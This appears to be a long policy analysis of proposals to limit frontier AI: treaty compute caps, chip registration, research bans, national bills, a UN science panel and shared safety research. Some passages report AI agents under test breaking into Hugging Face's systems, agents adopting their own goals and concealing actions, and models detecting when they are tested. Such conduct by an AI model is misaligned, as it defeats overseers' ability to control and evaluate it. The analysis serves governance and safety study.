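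The upper limit is very low by current standards. xAI used about 350 times the limit to train Grok 3, and DeepSeek used four times the limit to train DeepSeek-R1. By the usual rule of thumb for estimating training compute, a model with 20 billion parameters trained on eight trillion tokens would fall just under it. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the leading models of August 2025 because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and they consider setting it too high far worse than setting it too low. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty also set limits below what its parties already had, and required them to scrap dozens of ships.

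An Executive Council would run the treaty. Its only initial members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately for up to thirty days. Amendments would take effect for everyone as soon as the council agreed on them, whereas an amendment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

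Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had drafted a forerunner two years earlier. Under *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), states would ban AI systems above a "moratorium threshold", also 10²⁴ FLOP, and regulate developers above a "danger threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP. The ban covered possession and use as well as development, so read literally, it would have outlawed GPT-4, which was already on sale. A future agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. The main additions in MIRI's draft are a size limit for unregistered chip clusters and restrictions on research.

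### What sixteen chips can do

Each party would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a registered and monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. The US export rule of November 2026 has a higher threshold of about 760 H100s.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, sixteen of them perform

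16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

The time they need to reach each threshold is

10²² / (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 18 days, and

10²⁴ / (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

Scher and colleagues assume 50% use and eight-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, and get 7.3 days and two years.

On either set of assumptions, someone with an unregistered cluster could cross the lower threshold within weeks, so at that level the treaty depends largely on honesty. Reaching the upper threshold would take so long that few people would try. Linking several small clusters would be faster. Ten of them would need about 73 days at the speeds MIRI assumes and cost about $5 million. The draft therefore treats chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, though inspectors would have trouble noticing such a network.

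The draft's timetable for registering existing clusters follows the same arithmetic.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registration deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The authorities should find a cluster of any given size at about the time it could finish a prohibited run, or slightly earlier. However, these deadlines come from an appendix, and Article V gives parties only 120 days to register everything above 16 chips. Negotiators would have to choose between the two, and the longer deadline is more realistic because clusters of fewer than 100 chips don't show up on satellite images or stand out in electricity records.

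Better algorithms would undermine all these figures. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take only 10²² after

ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

A developer could then train such a model on sixteen unregistered chips in 18 days without approval. To prevent this, the parties would have to cut the thresholds and the permitted cluster size by two-thirds every year. The sixteen-chip limit would fall to five chips after one year and two after the next, and inspectors would soon have to search for ordinary computers. Progress can also be sudden. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

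### Restrictions on research

Article VIII of MIRI's draft agreement is meant to slow the search for better algorithms. It restricts research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training spread across multiple sites, and on designing or making better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would still be allowed as long as it did not advance general abilities.

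Governments and scientists have restricted dangerous information and research before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. American courts never settled whether this violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines that ruled out some dangerous genetic experiments.

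Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could keep in touch with a group of that size, which is much smaller than the chip industry, where the most relevant companies have about a million employees. It would be hard to define which research to ban, since a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train will often do the same for a general one. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as necessary.

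The draft also leaves people largely free to run existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. Unreleased models have since found mathematical weaknesses in encryption, and models that can do that can probably also help find better training methods. A treaty signed now would therefore have to cover how people use existing models, which MIRI's researchers expected to be harder to monitor than training.

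### States outside the agreement

A single country outside the treaty could defeat its purpose, so the draft strictly limits non-parties' access to computing hardware. Parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them. Even sales of ordinary processors, including those in modern phones, would need the technical body's approval. Non-parties could still rent computing power in monitored data centers. The main benefit of joining would be the right to own AI chips.

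If trade restrictions failed, Article XII would let a party take "Protective Actions" against any state, inside or outside the treaty, on credible evidence that someone there was trying to build superintelligence. Sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council would normally come first. A party could then hack the project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data center. The other parties would promise not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence and cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

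A strike on a state that has not joined the treaty would probably be illegal without the UN Security Council's approval. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a non-party. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading. If the treaty conflicts with the Charter, the Charter prevails. Supporters could reply that great powers sometimes strike without approval anyway, and that a written rule at least requires them to state their reasons and stop once the threat is gone.

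Leaving the treaty would give a state little freedom, because it would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its registered clusters and chip-making equipment. The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, could hardly withdraw on these terms.

### Entry in stages

Scher and colleagues sketch one possible route to the full treaty in six stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, banks or hospitals. Next they would open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems, and notify each other of very large training runs. They would then negotiate the limits and test ways to check them, and the treaty would come only in the fourth stage. The world would work on making superintelligence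 safe in the fifth stage and build it in the sixth.

The incident channel that the two countries announced in September 2026 would fit the second stage. But a slow approach conflicts with the reason for the treaty, because while the countries build trust, more chips accumulate that inspectors must later find, and developers keep improving their algorithms.

### The campaign of 2026

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported building it. The campaign reached legislatures in 2026.

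In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026, using a procedure that gives backbenchers a few minutes to propose a law. The bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government said the bill was not the right approach. In November, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to lead a debate on regulating advanced AI, which Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes as the first in the House of Commons.

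Miotti, who co-wrote the 2023 treaty, now leads ControlAI, the campaign group that published the lawmakers' letter. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another "warning shot".

That article appeared on 23 September, the day Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a US bill. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares to the penalty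 for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

Neither bill would bind another country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would need perhaps two years. For supporters of a ban, national laws are therefore useful mainly as a step towards a treaty.

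### The critics and the reply

Both the bills and the treaty have trouble defining what to ban. According to Cappelletti, the American bill covers any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or could destroy or disempower humanity. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. MIRI's draft avoids this objection by setting numerical limits, but those limits would block new versions of many ordinary commercial models.

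A more basic objection is that the danger does not exist. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who formerly led AI research at Meta, has long dismissed fears that AI will wipe out humanity and argues that larger language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, states would give up a great deal under the treaty to prevent something that was not going to happen. His claim about language models is harder to maintain now that they find software flaws better than nearly all people do. If superintelligence instead came from a different kind of AI, developers might need far less compute to build it, and the treaty's compute cap would miss it, a weakness that Scher and colleagues concede.

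They reply that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since governments impose strict rules against far smaller risks, for example in nuclear power. They cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That share is alarming, but most respondents gave a lower figure, and the survey did not cover whether a treaty like this one would reduce the risk. Someone who accepts the 10% could still oppose the treaty if they thought secret projects would probably continue under it.

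The authors admit that the lost benefits would be large. They expect the world to forgo useful abilities, the United States to give up its lead, and industry and financial markets to suffer. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, Anthropic almost certainly could not have trained Claude Mythos Preview, and thousands of flaws it found would still be undiscovered. But defenders would also not be racing to repair them before attackers get an equally capable model.

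Critics also worry about concentration of power. The treaty would put AI chips in a limited number of monitored buildings, let officials track researchers' careers, and give two governments control over the rules. Scher and colleagues answer that the current path is worse, because whoever builds a controllable superintelligence first could gain unrivalled economic and military power, and perhaps one to ten people would control it. That is a good reason to fear the race to superintelligence, but it does not justify letting the United States and China amend the treaty without other states' consent. The two governments could give other states votes on the council and keep the same limits on training.

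### How such a treaty would end

MIRI's draft has no end date. MIRI suggests that states might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had years of success and agreed on methods that work, strong controls on misuse were in place, and a monitored global project was ready to proceed carefully. It does not say who would decide that these conditions had been met. Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which lets the parties raise the cap, from a termination condition, which ends the treaty. None of the arms and environmental treaties that Finke reviewed includes a condition under which the whole treaty ends because it has achieved its purpose.

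A good relaxation condition would track the danger even when companies with billions at stake try to satisfy it only on paper. The parties would also need to be able to agree on whether someone had met it. Finke's ratings of several options show that these aims conflict.

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers can spend the time preparing to race |
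| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone could cause incidents to keep the cap in place |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | A state whose membership is required can block it |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Experts have not agreed on a measure |

Even a precise safety test can mislead. Finke describes one in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful output on ten test cases, and none succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A council of experts could make a broader judgment, such as whether raising the cap would make extinction more likely over the next 25 years. But governments might weigh the risks differently and would be reluctant to give outsiders the final word.

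Finke therefore recommends working out the conditions for relaxing the cap after it is in force. At the start of a five-year term, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If they could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. The organisation would have time to learn from the halt, and no government would have to accept conditions it had not seen. The deadline is the weak point, because a party that wanted the cap to lapse could block both the conditions and the extension. It would be safer to make the extension automatic unless most parties voted against it.

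The cap would also loosen in effect over those five years unless it was lowered. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, it would rise by a factor of 3⁵ = 243. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a model about as capable as one trained with 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, roughly two-thirds of the compute used to train Grok 3.

The four-month notice period is meant to let a party leave before an outsider could finish a rival data center. Finke based it on the fastest construction so far, although the quickest gigawatt-scale site now planned will take twelve months. The notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in one study. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

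The four-month figure assumes a cap roughly equal to what one large American data center contributes to a frontier training run. It doesn't work for MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which an outsider with 1,000 H100s could reach in twelve days. At that level, no practical notice period would protect a party from being overtaken, and the parties would have to rely on keeping chips from outsiders. MIRI's twelve-month notice period protects the states that stay by giving them time to see the departing state's chips removed.

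### A limit on ability, measured by perplexity

A limit based directly on what a model can do might not need separate conditions for relaxing it. Finke mentions a ban on systems that can copy themselves without help or carry out cyberattacks above a certain level, but notes that nobody has defined such levels in a way that developers could not get around.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. States could write the same kind of limit into a treaty.

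To measure perplexity, testers give the model a text and record the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product of those probabilities is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a treaty would set a minimum perplexity for all models.

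Such a limit would not loosen as training methods improved. A developer who found a way to train with a seventh of the compute would reach the limit sooner and have to stop there. The parties would therefore have less need to restrict research on training methods, a restriction that is one of the most objectionable parts of MIRI's draft.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A model can become much better at programming or hacking this way without predicting ordinary text any better. MIRI's compute cap does not have this loophole,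 because it counts reinforcement learning as training.

Gaming the perplexity test would be a serious problem in a treaty between rivals. A developer could make a model's predictions less precise during the test and restore them afterwards. Inspectors can count chips without running a model, but to measure perplexity they would have to run the model on text the developer had never seen. Someone would also have to judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate for the next limit, which is much the same task Finke gives to a new organisation.

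Measuring perplexity could still help the people who manage a compute cap. MIRI's draft already lets the technical body test models that developers train within the limits. If models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP predicted the same secret texts better each year, the body would know that algorithms were improving despite the restrictions and could estimate how far to lower the cap.

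## The UN scientific panel and agreement on the risks

Supporters and opponents of a ban on superintelligence disagree mainly about how likely a catastrophe is, and both can cite eminent scientists. The same disagreement comes up whenever governments discuss a treaty on frontier AI. Governments could promise to support a common process for assessing the evidence. The UN created a scientific panel for this purpose in 2025, but no state has to help it or act on its findings.

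### Forty experts with no right to data

The UN General Assembly founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, without a vote. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and write a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can also write briefs on particular subjects. The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments and others discuss the panel's report.

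The Secretary-General chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). Governments could nominate people, and there was also an open call. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and 34 other countries have one.

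The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee, whom it linked to a state-owned bank.

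Oweke, a former negotiator for the bloc of developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and a larger role in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so the panel has to write its own rules of procedure.

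The panel is not allowed to study military AI. It depends on voluntary contributions, and the General Assembly may decide in the session that opens in September 2027 whether to continue it. The most serious limit for frontier safety is that nobody has to give the panel any data.

### The preliminary report and the Geneva Dialogue

The panel's members first met in March 2026 and had about three months to produce a preliminary report, which appeared on 1 July. They warned chiefly that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Government experts mostly see the test data that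 developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

The panel found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. It also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found little evidence of how well they work, so predictions about a treaty's effects should be cautious.

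The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. But Guterres told governments at the launch, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026).

The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The European Union stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic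 growth. Several policy experts at a later discussion thought the meeting was a partial success, but others found it abstract. The governments' ranking suggests that many of them would want help using AI in return for accepting safety duties.

The sharpest criticism came from Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave, and it had published no declarations of members' interests. Oweke notes that four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel warns against relying on developers' own tests but then uses evidence from developers to support its claims about capabilities. That objection is a little harsh,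 since the panel had no right to better evidence. Their complaint about how the report treats disagreement is stronger. The panel's task includes recording where scientists disagree, yet its report presents a "broad consensus" and notes only that no member need endorse every point, so a government cannot tell which findings were in dispute.

The panel's first brief, released on 21 September, covered a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty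 as a sign that AI would stay controllable.

That day in New York, several panel members warned against apocalyptic talk, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. A reporter had asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said that the people building AI thought it might wipe out humanity within this decade. Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa complained that people treat the risk either as the end of everything or as insignificant. Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, on which they still disagree.

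These remarks are compatible with the brief, in which the panel wrote that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. But Barral's employer has an interest in how frightening AI sounds, and published declarations of interest would make such statements easier to judge.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs an older assessment, which the countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), appeared in February 2026 and drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, including China, each nominated an adviser, as did the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries). The advisers give technical feedback on the drafts, but the experts have full discretion over the content. The United States backed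 the first edition but not the second.

The experts agree that AI has improved quickly in mathematics, programming and autonomous work, though unevenly, and that evidence for several risks has grown substantially. They judge that current methods of managing those risks are improving but insufficient. Pre-release tests have become less reliable, partly because some models can distinguish tests from real use.

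Experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI and how much it will reduce employment. It is also uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. Many of these disputes concern the future, so better data on today's models would narrow them but not end them.

In February, the experts judged that current AI systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, which they define as AI operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face breach in July does not refute that judgement, because people were able to stop the agents. But it comes much closer to meeting the UN panel's wider definition, under which people have lost control if they cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. If a treaty required warnings or a pause after a "loss of control", negotiators would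 have to choose between the two definitions.

### How the climate panel approves its text

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, gives governments a much larger role. They approve the outline of each report and nominate candidates to write it, and a bureau of elected scientists chooses the authors. Other experts review the first draft, and both experts and governments review the second. For the 2021 volume on the physical science, the authors had to answer more than 78,000 comments.

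In the last step, delegates meet for a week or two to approve the summary for policymakers. They go through it on a screen, one sentence at a time, and any government can ask for a change. The authors attend and can refuse wording that contradicts the full report. A sentence passes when no government still objects. Governments accept the much longer full report without editing it line by line.

| | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
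|---|---|---|---|
| Role of governments | Appoint the members | Nominate advisers | Nominate authors, review drafts, approve the summary |
| Final say on the text | The members | The experts who write it | Governments, within what the authors accept |
| Frequency | Yearly, with briefs | Roughly yearly, with updates | Every six to seven years |
| Scope | All non-military AI | General-purpose AI, mainly its risks | Climate change |

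Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to dispute a finding later. In 2021, both oil exporters and small island states approved the statement that human influence on warming is "unequivocal", so climate negotiators no longer had to argue about it.

But governments can weaken or remove what they dislike. In 1995 they argued over whether human influence on the climate was "appreciable" and settled on "discernible". In 2014 they cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from a summary, though the material stayed in the underlying report. Approval does not guarantee lasting support. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC.

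The delay would be worse for AI. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, the slower end of the range that the UN panel cites, then over a six-year cycle it grows by a factor of

2^(72/7) ≈ 1,200.

If it doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of about 3.3 in a year, or by 8 if it doubles every four months. A yearly report is therefore out of date on capabilities before the next one appears. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed that the panel's working groups publish a report, an update six months later, and special reports on urgent topics. The groups would release each as a preliminary draft as soon as they approved it.

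Governments could still approve the parts that change slowly, such as definitions, methods of measurement and a short list of accepted facts. Approval could take place once a year with a fixed deadline, after which the scientists' wording would stand and any objections would appear beside it. Experts would publish everything else without approval, within weeks of a major incident or a new kind of model. They could also copy the IPCC's calibrated language, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Tucker and colleagues recommend such wording because it shows how strong the evidence for each claim is.

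### Money, experts and answers

A treaty could require developer states to fund such a body, nominate experts without controlling them, respond to its findings, and give it test results.

Funding the panel would be the simplest requirement. If the panel needed $20 million a year and parties shared the cost in the same proportions as the UN's regular budget, the United States would pay 22%, or $4.4 million, and China about 20%, or $4 million. Both amounts are trivial next to the cost of a frontier model. The money should go into a common fund, as Tucker and colleagues suggest, so that no donor can link its contribution to a particular report. Other parties could easily see whether a state had paid.

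Each developer state could promise to nominate qualified people, including some who work for neither the government nor an AI company, and an independent committee would choose among them. The state would also promise not to instruct, punish or recall anyone chosen, and to let them travel. UN panel members already promise not to take instructions from governments, but governments have made no matching promise. Such a promise would be hard to enforce, because a scientist whose laboratory depends on state money can tell what the government might not welcome without being instructed.

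The duty to respond would give the findings some force without letting scientists make policy. Within 90 days of a report or brief, a government would have to publish what it accepts, what it will do, and why it rejects the rest. The British government has a similar duty to answer its independent climate advisers' yearly progress report by 15 October. A government could reply vaguely, but its legislature and the other parties to the treaty could then press it on specific points.

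### Access to unreleased test results

The duty to give access matters most because without it, the other three duties would only improve reviews of what developers choose to publish. Published results are becoming less informative, since leading models score near the maximum on many tests and may recognise when they are being tested. The most important evidence often concerns models that are not on sale. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find weaknesses in widely used encryption, and outside scientists still cannot examine the methods.

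A party could promise to send the panel a file on each frontier model within 30 days of completing its tests. The file would list the tests, the scores, the tools the model had, whether its safeguards were on, and any sign that the model had detected that it was being tested. It would leave out the weights, the training methods, and any instructions that could help an attacker. A small group of panel members, bound to secrecy, would read the files in a secure room and publish only their conclusions.

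The makers of CFCs accepted a similar arrangement in the 1970s, when they began giving their production figures to independent accountants, who published totals without revealing any one company's output. The Montreal Protocol later required its parties to report national production, imports and exports every year. One developer's test results would be harder to hide in a total because there are so few frontier developers, but the panel could report, for example, that at least two unreleased models had completed a simulated attack.

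Governments are still unlikely to agree. An American executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government up to 30 days of access to models before release but doesn't require it, and a classified process decides which models it covers. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House is not publishing its framework for evaluating frontier models. The panel includes citizens of China, Russia and Iran, and American officials would worry that whatever it learned would reach those governments. As with incident warnings, the United States would give up more than China. Developers also have reasons to resist, since a bad result could help a competitor or a plaintiff.

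A weaker version might be acceptable, in which a party could withhold a file on security grounds but would have to tell the panel. Released models are public knowledge, so anyone could notice a missing file, and the panel could state how much of the frontier it had not seen. That check would not work for models that a company uses only internally, unless the government knew about them and disclosed them.

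### Whether agreement has to come first

Some governments may argue that they should not accept binding rules until scientists agree on the risks of AI. Some rules to protect the ozone layer came before scientists agreed on the size of the danger, although the ozone treaties are often cited as proof that the science must be settled first. Two chemists proposed in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while scientists still disagreed about how much ozone would be lost. In 1979, the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual loss of about 16% of the ozone layer. In 1984, it predicted only 2–4%.

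Scientists had also not settled the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Researchers flying through the hole that month collected the strongest evidence that chlorine from CFCs was responsible, but did not announce their first results until two weeks after the signing. Governments did have a joint international assessment from the mid-1980s, and most scientists accepted the basic chemistry but disagreed about how large the harm would be.

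Agreement among scientists has not stopped emissions from rising, even though governments have approved increasingly firm climate findings line by line. Such agreement may help a treaty, but the two cases show that full agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for states to act.

A simple calculation shows why two governments can accept the same rule while disagreeing about the risk. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion and a testing rule would halve its yearly probability, p. The rule is worth its cost, C, if

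p × 0.5 × $1 trillion > C.

If the rule costs $2 billion a year, it pays for itself whenever the annual risk, p, is above 0.4%. A government that puts the risk at 1% and one that puts it at 10% should both sign. A stricter limit that reduced the risk by the same amount but cost $20 billion a year would pay for itself only if p were above 4%, so only the second government should sign. The parties therefore need to agree more closely on the risk when a commitment costs more. Someone who thinks extinction is possible would put the damage far higher and accept much stricter rules.

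Rules made early can also be wrong. Tucker and colleagues fear that calling existing law unfit for frontier models will push governments into reckless interventions, and they cite the June order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5. The government reversed that order within three weeks, but a treaty would be much harder to reverse.

The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by requiring parties to review their controls at least every four years, based on scientific assessments. An AI treaty could require a review every year and a vote on its thresholds within 90 days of each report. Inexpensive duties such as testing and incident warnings could start at once, and the parties could tighten or drop them as the evidence changed.

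## The Singapore Consensus and contributions to shared safety research

A scientific panel can report what researchers know about AI risks, but the research to reduce those risks needs funding. States could commit by treaty to contribute money, staff or computing power to shared safety research. Scientists from the United States and China have already agreed on what such research should cover, and several governments have tested models together, but no treaty appears to require any state to contribute.

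### What scientists agreed on in Singapore

On 18 and 19 May 2026, Singapore hosted more than 100 researchers and officials from 13 countries. Their conclusions appeared in July as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). The steering committee included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Staff of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes also contributed, but the list of contributors appears to include nobody from CAISI, the American institute.

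The Singapore Consensus began as a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas. It went through several rounds of comments and revision, and kept the points on which most participants agreed. This process makes it easier to agree on a list than on a ranking, and the contributors still disagree about what should come first, which a fund with a limited budget would have to decide.

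The priorities fall into four areas:

- **Risk assessment** includes tests that still work when a model can tell that someone is testing it.
- **Development** covers ways to build safer models, such as removing weapons-related material from training data.
- **Control** means monitoring a system in use and stopping it if necessary.
- **Societal resilience** covers preparation for harm that gets past the other safeguards, for example by repairing software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

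The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), came from a meeting with participants from 11 countries. Max Tegmark of MIT, one of the contributors, told Euronews (2025) that the Paris summit that year had left a "misimpression" that people disagree about AI safety. The 2025 edition had three areas and treated resilience as a small part of control. In the new edition, Bengio and colleagues make resilience a separate area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also pay more attention to open-weight models and to developers' use of AI to supervise other AI. A new companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires.

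Both editions argue that rivals can share some of this work. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety, because a crash can make passengers afraid of flying with anyone. Bengio and colleagues go further and write that no country benefits when AI incidents occur, which is too strong because a country's companies could win customers after a rival's accident. Still, two states can both gain from research that lowers a shared risk and gives neither an advantage.

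### Which research is safe to share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four dangers of such cooperation. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere or help the rival catch up. It could also reveal other secrets, such as how a country defends its power grid, or let the rival hide a flaw in shared software. They judge that states can cooperate more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

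A method for proving how much compute a developer used in a training run is one of the safer things to share. It lets the other side check the developer's stated figure without learning anything that would improve its own models. Joint work also helps because neither government would fully trust a method that the other had built alone. Inspectors might still learn how a data center is protected, or a party might build a way to fake results into the method. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the method openly and paying people who find flaws in it.

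Elicitation techniques are much riskier to share. Testers use them to get the best possible performance out of a model, because otherwise they would underestimate the danger. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. If American testers discovered a similar trick that made models better at hacking, their Chinese colleagues could apply it to Chinese models the same day.

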